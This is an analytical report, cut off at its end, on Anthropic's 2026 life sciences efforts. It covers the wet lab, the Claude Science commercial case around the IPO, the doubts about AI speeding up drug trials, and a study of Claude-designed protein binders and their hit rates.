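Anthropic introduced its life sciences research group on September 23, 2026, in the post *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. The week before, Kauderer-Abrams had confirmed to Reuters that the group had a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area. SynBioBeta had already mentioned Anthropic's wet labs in May, though many headlines presented the lab as a secret.

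The group formed in the spring of 2026 to do basic research. Claude searches large collections of DNA for unstudied protein families and suggests what the proteins might do, and the group tests these ideas in the laboratory. A spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory was "not for drug discovery specifically", so reports that treat it as the home of the June programme go beyond what the company has said.

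This research follows Amodei's essay more closely than anything else Anthropic does. He argued that progress depends on a few discoveries of new tools, and several of the best came from odd molecules in microbes. Anthropic gives the example of Taq polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA at high temperatures. Scientists found it in a bacterium from a Yellowstone hot spring, and it became the basis of PCR, the copying method behind many diagnostic tests. Another example is restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to cut up viral DNA. Researchers used them to move genes between organisms, and the biotechnology industry grew out of that work.

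These are famous successes, and most enzymes biologists have catalogued never became tools. Claude may well find new protein families quickly, because it can read far more DNA sequences than a person. Finding out which families are useful requires experiments and takes much longer.

### Why training and experiments share a team

Anthropic wrote that its new way of working required its own laboratory and a single team to do everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. Kauderer-Abrams had described the underlying problem at the SynBioBeta conference in May. A computer can check a model's answers when it learns mathematics or programming, but in biology, he said, there is often "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train on.

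An experiment can sometimes supply the answer to a question used in training. Suppose Claude predicts that an unknown enzyme cuts RNA, and two experts disagree about it. The laboratory can make the enzyme, mix it with RNA and look for fragments. Whatever the result, the people who train Claude then have a question with a tested answer. If no fragments appear and they work next to the scientists, they also know whether the enzyme failed to cut or somebody used the wrong buffer.

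This is the best argument for the laboratory, and Anthropic needs it because, if it wanted only the experiments, it could have paid contract laboratories to run them. It does use outside partners for some of its work, but Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that Anthropic could do certain things "much faster in our own hands" and that it also wanted first-hand experience. The argument's weakness is scale. A programming model can be trained on a huge number of problems that a computer marks in seconds, whereas one laboratory might produce a few thousand good answers in a year. The results may therefore be more useful for testing Claude than for training it.

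Anthropic hopes automation will help. In August it released the Model Hardware Standard, which lets Claude control laboratory equipment. Deutscher explains that researchers usually have to write scripts to run several instruments in the right order. With the standard, Claude can write the scripts, notice errors and fix them. Reuters's sources said Anthropic wanted Claude to direct robots with little human help, though Kauderer-Abrams said this work was in its "very early innings".

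In September, human scientists still did all the laboratory work, according to the Anthropic post quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Jandali's claim that Claude could run the work therefore did not yet match practice in Anthropic's own laboratory. Claude could suggest a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but people had to carry them out, so the speed of the physical world limited Anthropic, as Amodei had expected.

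### Mission or good business?

Any company that sells software to biologists would want much of what Anthropic has built. It would hire experienced scientists, use its own products, look for training data that its rivals don't have, and want a drug programme that impressed customers without competing with them. The need to "live it" is a sound reason for all of this, but it would apply equally to a company with no public mission.

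The mission explains other decisions better. On July 20, Anthropic (2026) invited applications for grants to study rare diseases, the first themed call of its AI for Science programme. It also has a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, according to a summary on daily.dev. Part of the partnership is for vaccines and treatments for conditions such as polio, HPV and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The partners also plan to release datasets and benchmarks openly. A company interested only in sales would have less reason to pay for datasets that its competitors can use. Still, some of the support comes as credits for Claude, which probably cost Anthropic less than their face value and bring in new users.

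Anthropic's scientific and commercial motives don't usually conflict. If Claude helps scientists, Anthropic speeds up research by selling it to them. The motives would conflict if the drug programme found a good candidate for a disease with no market. Anthropic would then have to pay for trials that could never earn their cost back, find someone else to pay, or put the drug aside. By September 2026, Anthropic had not taken any drug into human trials.

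## The commercial case: revenue, the stock listing and rivals

Many outside observers see Anthropic's science products mainly as a way to make money. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026) called the application "a revenue bet ahead of a planned listing". MedCity News, which covers the healthcare business, wrote that Anthropic was courting the sector to earn more outside coding, and that customers in the drug industry could be "a major plus for the investor pitch". The industry looks attractive because it is rich and spends years on analysis and paperwork that Claude might do faster.

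### The customers and their budgets

Drug companies are probably the most valuable customers. Nine of the ten largest had signed up to use Claude by October 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026). Sanofi, AbbVie and AstraZeneca all use it. Anthropic also sells through Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses.

At the Claude Science launch, Bristol Myers Squibb chief executive Chris Boerner said his company uses AI to screen all its small-molecule candidates (conventional chemical drugs), and many of its larger molecules, before they reach a wet lab. He expected the company to beat its target of cutting development times by 30%. He was talking about AI tools in general, so it is unclear how much of this work uses Claude.

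Anthropic told investors that the world would spend more than $2 trillion on medicines in 2026. That is roughly the drug industry's income, and only a small part of it could ever go to an AI supplier. Research budgets are a better guide to Anthropic's potential sales. According to The Decoder, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis put the big drug companies' combined spending on research and development at $150 billion to $200 billion a year. One percent of that would be $1.5 billion to $2 billion, or 2% to 3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 pace. For these sales to make up a tenth of revenue at that pace, Anthropic would need 3% to 5% of those budgets, much of which pays for clinical trials.

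Drug companies invest heavily in AI. Eli Lilly agreed in March to pay up to $2.75 billion to expand its work with Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, BioSpace reported. But Lilly was paying for potential drugs, which are worth far more to it than software.

Hospitals have a different reason to buy AI tools, which can increase their revenue. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) points out that these tools are making care more expensive because they document treatment more thoroughly. American hospitals can often charge insurers and patients more for well-documented care, so such a tool can pay for itself even if it saves no staff time.

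Universities bring in much less money, and Anthropic gives many of their scientists free seats. Anthropic could still benefit later, because doctoral students who learn to work with Claude may ask for it when they join a drug company.

### Coding as the model

Anthropic hopes to repeat in science what it did in programming. Eric Kauderer-Abrams said in October 2025 that he wanted life science work to run on Claude "in the same way that that happens today with coding", SiliconANGLE reported. Coding tools at first completed single lines and later became agents that write whole programs. At the Claude Science launch, Anthropic showed an image comparing AI's progress in research with its earlier progress in coding, Buntz reported.

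That change would also raise Anthropic's income from each customer. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that customers who pay by usage supplied 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. Having an agent analyse data for two hours uses far more of Claude than asking for a summary of a paper. Drug companies that let Claude "run the work", as Zubair Jandali told them it could, would therefore pay much more.

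Anthropic's coding business is valuable, but the company needs other markets as well. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst note written before the public filing, put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of the enterprise coding market at 54%. Customers had built the tool so deeply into their software systems and compliance procedures that a better model from a rival would not easily displace it. But the analysts saw a risk in depending on coding, which might stop growing before Anthropic had found other markets.

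Drug research could become another such market. The Next Web argued in April that whichever general model became embedded in it would capture "an enormous and recurring revenue stream". A company that has tested a Claude workflow for regulatory documents would have to test any replacement too, which gives it a reason to stay. But Anthropic's connectors use an open standard, and another model could follow the written instructions in a skill, both of which make leaving easier. There are also far fewer drug researchers than programmers.

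### The listing and the accounts

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its registration statement, the S-1, which it said gave it "the option to go public" (Anthropic, 2026). It had just raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. It released Claude Science on June 30 and made the S-1 public on October 26. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, and ended its first day of trading, November 19, with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

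The first public version of the S-1 had full accounts only to the end of June. An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
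| First | $4.7 billion | – | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. The company had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). About 250 of them brought in at least $10 million.

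Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half had little to do with the cost of running Claude. The company had borrowed money through notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Franzen attributes about $72.4 billion of the total to the notes and similar instruments. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash over the same six months.

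The third-quarter operating loss reflects a more serious problem. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and high prices, along with a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI that quarter, partly because users disliked some of its models.

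Anthropic has since committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Tully calculated that 70% of an earlier total of $630 billion could not be cancelled. But most customers can reduce their use of Claude whenever they like. This makes new markets very important to Anthropic, though drug research alone could pay for only a small part of these commitments.

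### No figure for life sciences

Pharmaphorum's report on the prospectus gives no revenue figure for life sciences or healthcare, and neither do the broader accounts by Franzen, Tully, Nolan and Rijo. Anthropic does not appear to have published one elsewhere.

Without that figure, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the growth came from scientists, or whether sales to drug companies cover the cost of the biologists and laboratory. The customer count doesn't show this either. A drug company may be a large customer because its programmers use Claude Code, while its chemists hardly use Claude. A company with 500 scientists on Claude could also look like any other business account.

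Even Anthropic may find it hard to measure what Claude Science earns, because a laboratory may upgrade its subscription to use several products.

A company that is selling shares has good reason to publish impressive numbers, but Anthropic apparently did not publish its life sciences revenue. This suggests that the revenue was still small next to coding, though the evidence is weak because Anthropic may not keep separate accounts for each industry.

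### What rivals sell

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. *Researchers say Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help* (Poltorak, 2026) called Claude Science Anthropic's answer to GPT-Rosalind. The timing makes this plausible for the application itself, although Anthropic had been selling to biologists since October 2025.

| Supplier | Product | What the customer gets |
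| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Science | A workbench in which general Claude models use scientific tools |
| OpenAI | GPT-Rosalind | A model specialised in biology, for approved US companies |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Health | A section of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records |
| Google DeepMind | AlphaFold | Predictions of protein structures |
| Google DeepMind | AI Co-Clinician | Agents that support patients under a doctor's authority |
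| Isomorphic Labs | Drug research | Drug candidates, developed alone or with drug companies |
| Amazon | Bio Discovery | Biology tools in which each customer's data stays isolated |

GPT-Rosalind is a model OpenAI built for biological reasoning, while Claude Science is a workbench that gives a general model databases to search, software to run and a record of what it did. If a chemist asks why a promising compound kills liver cells, GPT-Rosalind should be better than a general model at suggesting causes and planning an experiment to distinguish them. Claude Science might look up similar compounds, calculate which features they share and draw the results.

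A workbench improves whenever Anthropic releases a better Claude model, without Anthropic having to train a separate model for biology. A specialised model may answer difficult biology questions better, but its maker has to keep it ahead of general models, which are improving quickly. OpenAI can also offer its specialised model only to approved customers, whereas anyone with a paid Claude subscription can use Claude Science.

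In practice, OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches overlap. OpenAI has a free plugin that connects its coding agent, Codex, to more than 50 biological databases and tools, according to HEAL Security. Anthropic has trained its general models in biology since Opus 4.6. A drug company will probably compare how well the two companies' products work on its own problems, and it can use both. The Allen Institute, one of Anthropic's founding research partners, was also an early user of OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind.

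Isomorphic Labs, an offshoot of Google DeepMind, has a different business, using its AI to develop drugs. It recently raised $2.1 billion, Axios reported. Its partners include Novartis, whose chief executive sits on Anthropic's board. A successful drug could earn Isomorphic far more than a supplier would earn from the software that helped design it, but most candidates fail. Anthropic's income from subscriptions and usage is steadier, because customers pay even when a project fails.

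Amazon and Google both sell Claude for life sciences through their cloud services, but they also compete with Anthropic by offering scientific tools of their own. Amazon has an advantage with cautious customers, because 19 of the 20 largest drug companies already use its cloud.

### A supplier that also looks for drugs

TipRanks reported that when Anthropic launched its first life sciences product in October 2025, it presented itself as a company that would help scientists, unlike Isomorphic, which developed its own drugs. Eight months later Anthropic announced a drug discovery programme, so it might now compete with its own customers.

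On July 1 Alex Karp, chief executive of the data analysis company Palantir, accused AI companies of "stealing" their customers' valuable business knowledge while charging them for the service. He was speaking on CNBC, where he had come to discuss Palantir's new product with Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware. Rieger, the managing editor of the Canadian technology site BetaKit, reported that the investors David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya had given similar warnings, and that all three men had interests in Anthropic's competitors. An executive whose company sells software that works without the cloud defended Karp in Fortune (2026).

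None of them offered evidence that Anthropic had used a drug company's data. Their interests don't make the worry unreasonable, though, and Rieger gave an example from another industry. Anthropic's launch of Claude Design reportedly surprised Figma, a design software company that had worked with Anthropic on AI tools.

A drug company might fear that Claude could learn from its unpublished results and pass that knowledge on to other users. Anthropic's terms for business customers rule out such training unless the customer agrees to it. But the company's questions can also be valuable. If its scientists spend a month asking about one obscure protein, a rival who knew this could guess their next target without seeing any of their data. A promise not to train on the conversations would not be enough to prevent that, so the company would also want to know which Anthropic employees could see them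 and whether the drug programme had access to any information about customers' use.

Anthropic's choice of neglected diseases removes much of the direct competition, but it reassures large companies more than small ones. Some biotech firms work only on rare inherited diseases, including muscular dystrophies, and Anthropic could become a serious competitor to them. These firms also have less power than Novartis to negotiate extra protection for their data. Nothing Anthropic has announced prevents it from choosing more profitable diseases later, and its current choice does nothing about confidentiality.

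EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* described partnerships as more likely than competition. Large drug companies have their own discovery tools and decades of private research data that AI companies lack. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a similar conflict of interest because it sells AI and cloud services to the industry while owning Isomorphic, but drug companies still work with Isomorphic.

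Drug companies' behaviour so far suggests that they do not see Anthropic as a dangerous competitor. Novo Nordisk agreed to use Claude Science in September, after the drug programme had become public, and Bristol Myers Squibb let Anthropic's scientists work with its own. However, drug companies may be keeping their most valuable projects away from Claude, which outsiders would not be able to see.

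### The timing as evidence of motive

Anthropic released Claude Science 29 days after submitting its draft S-1. It may have wanted to show investors a new market, or it may have wanted to speed up science and had the application ready in June. The timing fits both explanations, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

The earlier dates count against the idea that Anthropic turned to biology because of the listing. It was advertising for someone to lead the work in spring 2025, and it launched life sciences or healthcare products in October 2025 and January 2026. Releases were frequent enough that one was likely to fall between the draft filing and the first day of trading, whatever the motive. The listing may still have influenced the exact launch date and the size of the event.

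Anthropic's statements to investors are better evidence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism* cites an August Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was presenting its healthcare and biology work to potential investors as a way to improve public opinion of AI. In its prospectus, Anthropic later described the laboratory and the purchase of Coefficient Bio as investments in building "the best tools for the industry". So Anthropic used its science to sell shares, though a company with a sincere mission would probably have done the same.

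Public opinion also matters commercially to Anthropic because the company needs many new data centres, and communities in the United States have tried to stop them from being built. Lloyd Price, whose firm advises on digital health deals, told Axios that the industry's move into medicine was "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play". He thought real medical advances could change how people see AI, but said people kept asking him which drug discovery had come directly from it.

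CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* observed that since the listing, Anthropic has had to show investors that it can keep growing and make a profit. How it responds to that pressure could be better evidence of its motives than the launch date is. If Anthropic had to cut costs, it could easily justify continuing to sell to drug companies, but research on diseases with no market would be an obvious cut.

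## The doubters' case: what slows the making of medicines

For patients, Anthropic's motives matter less than whether faster work on a computer gets them medicines sooner. Many drug researchers doubt that it will make much difference. They generally accept that AI is good at suggesting molecules and analysing data. But most of the time and money is spent later, and most failures happen later, when researchers test what a molecule does in a living body.

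### Experiments and trials

Frank von Delft, a structural chemist at Oxford, told The Verge after Anthropic announced its drug programme that AI models "haven't yet come close to making experiments unnecessary". A promising molecule can turn out to be toxic, ineffective or impossible to store. He said Anthropic was "going to have to spend a lot on experiments" if it wanted to develop a drug. Matthew Todd of University College London and Namshik Han of Cambridge added that good public data on how chemicals behave in the body are scarce. AI models therefore need experiments to provide training data as well as to test their predictions.

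Trials in people take longest. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of 10.8 years and $671 million for the three phases, including the cost of failures. Fewer than 5% of the drugs get through all three.

Dario Amodei has speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replied that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of the disease, and about 84% of its Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But these trials have to count fractures, which are uncommon even in people at high risk, so they typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only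 two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

A drug that prevented nearly every fracture would need a smaller trial, as Amodei argues, but researchers would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group.

### Good molecules for the wrong targets

Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, describes a paper he published with Andreas Bender and others in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different stages of drug development. Better success in Phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, was among the most valuable improvements. Yet much AI research focuses on finding molecules that bind to a target, because data for that task are plentiful. Databases list more than a million biologically active molecules, while only thousands of drugs have reached the market.

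Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, compares these molecules to keys for the wrong locks. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. A better design tool could easily add one more drug aimed at those same targets. Koller expects AI to transform medicine eventually, but thinks scientists have not yet measured enough human biology for AI to find the cures in existing data.

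Shaywitz points out that a drug can have the right target and still fail because too little of it reaches the tissue or because the trial was poor. Marc Tessier-Lavigne blamed most clinical failures on the difficulty of identifying the patients who would respond. It would therefore go too far to say that most candidates fail because the target was wrong, but a molecule that binds more tightly would solve few of these problems.

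### Drug companies already use AI

Han told The Verge that companies apply AI at "every single stage of drug discovery". Bristol Myers Squibb, for instance, already uses it to screen all its small molecules. Claude's benefit is therefore only what it adds to the tools companies already have.

Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but that very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II. They quote Bender's group, which described AI's clinical impact as "disappointingly limited". That fairly describes the results so far, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because much of the money is too recent to have produced an approved drug and older AI tools could not do the range of work that Claude can.

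Some of that work is in the trials. In July 2026 ICON, a company that runs trials for drugmakers, agreed to give Claude to 40,200 staff. Anthropic said that problems enrolling patients delay up to 80% of trials (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules*). If Claude could find suitable patients faster, it would save time that better molecule design can't. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, feared AI would mostly handle easier jobs, such as statistics and regulatory writing, and doubted it would do the harder work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients.

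### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

In the best-known count, Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Most were still in trials in 2023. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the results for the compounds that had finished a phase.

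| Phase | Main question | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Usual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40% to 65% |
| II | Does it seem to work? | 4 of 10 (40%) | About 40% |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mainly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at making safe, well-behaved ones. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has brought no visible improvement there. This is what one would expect from Koller's argument.

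Ten drugs are too few to settle the matter, however. With four successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI-discovered drugs could still do much better or much worse in Phase II.

The Phase I result is stronger, but the comparison may be unfair. Bender's group noted that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, companies also use the label "AI-discovered" loosely, and many of the results come from their own announcements.

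Several well-known drug candidates have failed. Recursion's drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little sign of working (Fortune, 2025). *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get beyond an early trial. Most conventional drugs fail too, so a handful of failures is weak evidence about AI.

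The most encouraging result is for rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring from Insilico Medicine, which used AI to find both the target and the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. IntuitionLabs reports that over 12 weeks, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. Patients on lower doses did much less well. Insilico tested several doses, so each group was small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years. Treatment began in a 320-patient Phase III trial in September 2026.

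### Working through Narasimhan's estimate

In June, Vas Narasimhan estimated that approval could take seven or eight years instead of twelve, and that 16% of candidates could succeed instead of 8%. MedCity News' *Anthropic Launches Claude Science to Court Pharma Ahead of IPO* and The Decoder give the same figures. He said that experiments in cells, animals and people account for "about 60% of this timeline", and that the industry was stuck with that part.

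Sixty percent of twelve years is 7.2 years. The other 4.8 years are spent finding information and organising the work, and the total depends on how much of that time AI can remove.

| Share of the 4.8 years that AI removes | Time to approval |
| --- | --- |
| A quarter | 10.8 years |
| Half | 9.6 years |
| Five-sixths | 8.0 years |
| All of it | 7.2 years |

Reaching approval in eight years would require removing nearly all of these delays, and seven would also require slightly shorter experiments. Narasimhan thought the information delays could fall "almost to zero", but he said only that companies could reduce the operational ones "significantly". He did not say how the 4.8 years divide between the two. If they divide equally, and AI removes all of the information delays and half of the operational ones, approval would take 8.4 years. His estimate is therefore optimistic even on his own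 assumptions, though 8.4 years would still be a big improvement.

Doubling the success rate, by contrast, would turn 16 of every 100 candidates into approved drugs instead of 8. The table is for a company that starts 25 candidates every year, with the faster process taking 7.5 years. It counts only approvals of candidates started after the change.

| Time to approval | Success rate | Approvals after 20 years | Approvals after 40 years |
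| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 years | 8% | 16 | 56 |
| 7.5 years | 8% | 25 | 65 |
| 12 years | 16% | 32 | 112 |
| 7.5 years | 16% | 50 | 130 |

Speed alone gives this company nine more drugs by year 20, and the total is still nine higher at year 40, because each drug arrives earlier but the number per year stays the same. A higher success rate increases the number of drugs the company gets each year.

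The more valuable half of the estimate is also harder to support. Narasimhan expected the gain to come from better safety predictions and better molecules, and was unsure how much improved patient selection would help. He said choosing the right target remained the biggest challenge. About 70% of drugs already pass Phase I, according to FDA figures reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Even if every drug passed, an overall success rate of 8% would rise only to about 11%. The rest of the gain would have to come from Phases II and III. Safer drugs would help there too, but many candidates fail in those phases because they don't work.

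### The replies

Eric Kauderer-Abrams accepts much of the doubters' case. In October 2025 he said that Anthropic had "no illusions" about the physical limits of research, and that three-year trials would not suddenly take one month, according to CNBC's *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost*. He wanted to speed up the slow and expensive steps one at a time. Two weeks later he told Tech Brew that it was "too early to call it" on AI-designed drugs, because the first ones were just entering trials.

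The doubters' argument also suggests how AI could matter a great deal. Claude can help with the reading and data analysis that go into choosing a target. Shaywitz writes that a drug's chances improve substantially when there is strong evidence that its target drives the disease. If better choices raised Phase II success from 40% to 60%, 50% more drugs would pass, even if trials took just as long. Koller's objection still applies, because Claude can't find a cause of Alzheimer's in data that nobody has collected. But it could help with diseases for which the evidence exists and nobody has put it together.

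Cheaper early research could also make more diseases worth studying. Suppose a rare-disease drug would earn $70 million but cost $60 million in early research and $40 million in trials. No company would develop it. If AI cut the early research to $20 million, the total cost would fall to $60 million and the drug would make a small profit. The same saving would hardly matter for an osteoporosis drug that still needed $750 million of trials. The argument is therefore much stronger for diseases that need only small trials, which may include the childhood muscular dystrophies that Anthropic is working on.

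For common diseases, cheap early work could instead create a queue of drug candidates waiting for trials. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares Phase II to a slow toll booth, where a faster car doesn't help. If AI doubles the number of candidates but companies can afford only as many trials as before, the number of approved drugs will rise only if companies get better at choosing which candidates to test.

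Some of the delay comes from rules rather than biology. In Australia, most early trials need approval from an ethics committee, but the regulator only has to be notified. Industry leaders told Teslo that patients there get their first doses about twice as fast as in the United States. Regulators can also accept an earlier measurement in place of the final outcome, such as bone density instead of fractures. AI could help find such measurements, but getting bone density accepted took 12 years, partly because competing companies held the trial data. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that companies will probably push for shorter or smaller trials as discovery speeds up, and that the FDA will have to resist pressure to accept weaker evidence.

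### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of Phase II success rates between AI-discovered drugs and conventional drugs for similar diseases and targets. Researchers would need about 100 drugs in each group to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 40% one. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in clinical trials in early 2026, although "AI-designed" has no agreed definition. Phase II can take up to two years, so there could be enough results by around 2030.

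As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. The first could be zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the agency is due to decide on in early 2027. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered. A drug with the same target is also already on the market, so an approval would show that the molecule was good but not that AI can choose new targets. Rentosertib is a much better test because its target was new. Phase III trials usually take one to four years, so its results should come between late 2027 and 2030.

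Evidence about drugs found with Claude will take longer. If Anthropic had a finished candidate by the end of 2027, approval would come around 2035 on Narasimhan's faster timetable and around 2040 on the present one. Phase II results could arrive in the early 2030s. To count the results fairly, Anthropic and its customers would have to record Claude's contribution to each candidate before its trials begin. Otherwise they could credit Claude with the successes and leave out the failures.

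## What laboratory tests show about Claude's own science

Laboratories have already tested some of Claude's early-stage work, but nobody will know for years whether drugs found with Claude do better in trials. From August 2026, Anthropic published results on protein design, chemical analysis, scientific software and a search for new enzymes. Two outside laboratories measured more than a thousand of Claude's protein designs. Experiments have so far confirmed only the first part of the idea behind the enzyme search.

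### The protein design study

On August 18 Anthropic published a study in which two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed binders, which are small proteins meant to attach tightly to a chosen target. Shanehsazzadeh's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (2026), a technical report with Claude Science listed as first author, gives the full results, including the failures.

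The models worked in two kinds of session. In a multi-target session, a model had 48 hours and up to $50,000 of rented computing for 14 targets, or about $3,600 per target. In a single-target session, it had 24 hours and up to $10,000. The budget covered running specialised biology programs but not Claude's own usage, which Anthropic did not limit within the allotted time.

For each target, a session had to deliver 30 designs, ranked from most to least promising. With 30 extra designs for one difficult target, the total was 1,440 designs against 16 targets. One target, the mature form of the muscle protein GDF-8, clumped together during the tests and gave no usable measurements. That left 1,320 designs against 15 targets. Of these, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27%, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder.

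| Sessions | Designs counted | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time (two targets) | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a hit rate of 22% to 35%, depending on the set-up, compared with 10% to 15% for typical protein design campaigns. The 22% to 35% range leaves out the last row of the table. Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, but it also had 2.8 times as much computing per target, so either the narrower focus or the extra computing could explain the gain.

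Results depended more on the target than on the model. Across all sessions, 72 of 90 designs bound TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, but none of 90 bound maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein whose smooth surface gives binders little to attach to. Opus 4.8 produced several binders for TNFα, the inflammation signal that the arthritis drug Humira blocks, but Mythos Preview, generally the more capable model, produced none. Anthropic could not explain the difference.

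### How Claude chose and ran the programs

Claude did not work out the shapes of the proteins by itself. It ran open-source programs that protein designers already use, and it had to install each one first. A session went roughly like this for each target:

1. Claude read about the target and chose a patch of its surface to bind.
2. It used programs such as RFdiffusion3 and PXDesign to generate backbones, the folded chains that give a protein its shape.
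3. It used another program, usually SolubleMPNN, to find a sequence of amino acids that should fold into each shape.
4. It removed designs that resembled known proteins or one another.
5. It used three structure predictors to model each remaining design together with the target, and scored how confident they were that the two would fit.
6. It altered the best designs and scored them again.
7. It picked 30 and ranked them.

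Anthropic set many of the rules. Claude had to try at least 50 backbones from each of seven programs, and no program could supply more than half of the final 30. Within those limits, Claude decided which programs to rely on and which designs to improve. The designs the laboratories tested came from 24 combinations of backbone and sequence programs.

Anthropic had also chosen the score in step 5. It first tested possible scores on 3,532 older designs, 391 of which were known to bind. The three predictors give numbers on different scales, so the method converts each number into a standard score before averaging:

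z = (design's score − average score for that target) ÷ standard deviation

A design one standard deviation better than the average of its competitors gets a z-score of 1 from any predictor. The final ranking score was based mostly on these confidence measures, with a smaller weight on whether the predictors placed the design where Claude had intended it to bind.

The score worked well. Across the three main sets of sessions, 49% of the designs that Claude ranked first bound their targets, compared with 28% of all the designs in those rankings. A laboratory that tested only five designs per target would therefore still have a good chance of finding a binder. But Shanehsazzadeh found that Claude's ranking did about as well as the score alone, so any extra judgement Claude applied at this stage made no visible difference. The scores also did little to predict the failures, as the designs for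 maltose-binding protein scored almost as well as those for some of the successful targets.

### How much people steered

People did no design work after a session started. An operator approved requests for access, watched the accounts and told Claude to resume if a session crashed. The laboratories made the 30 designs for each target exactly as Claude delivered them.

Before Claude started, people chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words on how to run a design campaign. About a third of the prompt was scientific guidance, and the rest covered practical matters such as managing other agents, checking results and pacing the budget. Anthropic revised the practical parts over several trial runs until Claude could reliably keep going for a day or two. Claude also got a reading list with papers on design methods and reports from earlier competitions.

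For TNFα, people also stepped in afterwards, using a rule they had fixed in advance to order 30 extra designs that Claude had made and scored but not selected. These designs count towards the overall hit rate. "Autonomous" fairly describes the 24 or 48 hours in which Claude worked, but an expert had already made many of the decisions a beginner would get wrong.

### What the two laboratories measured

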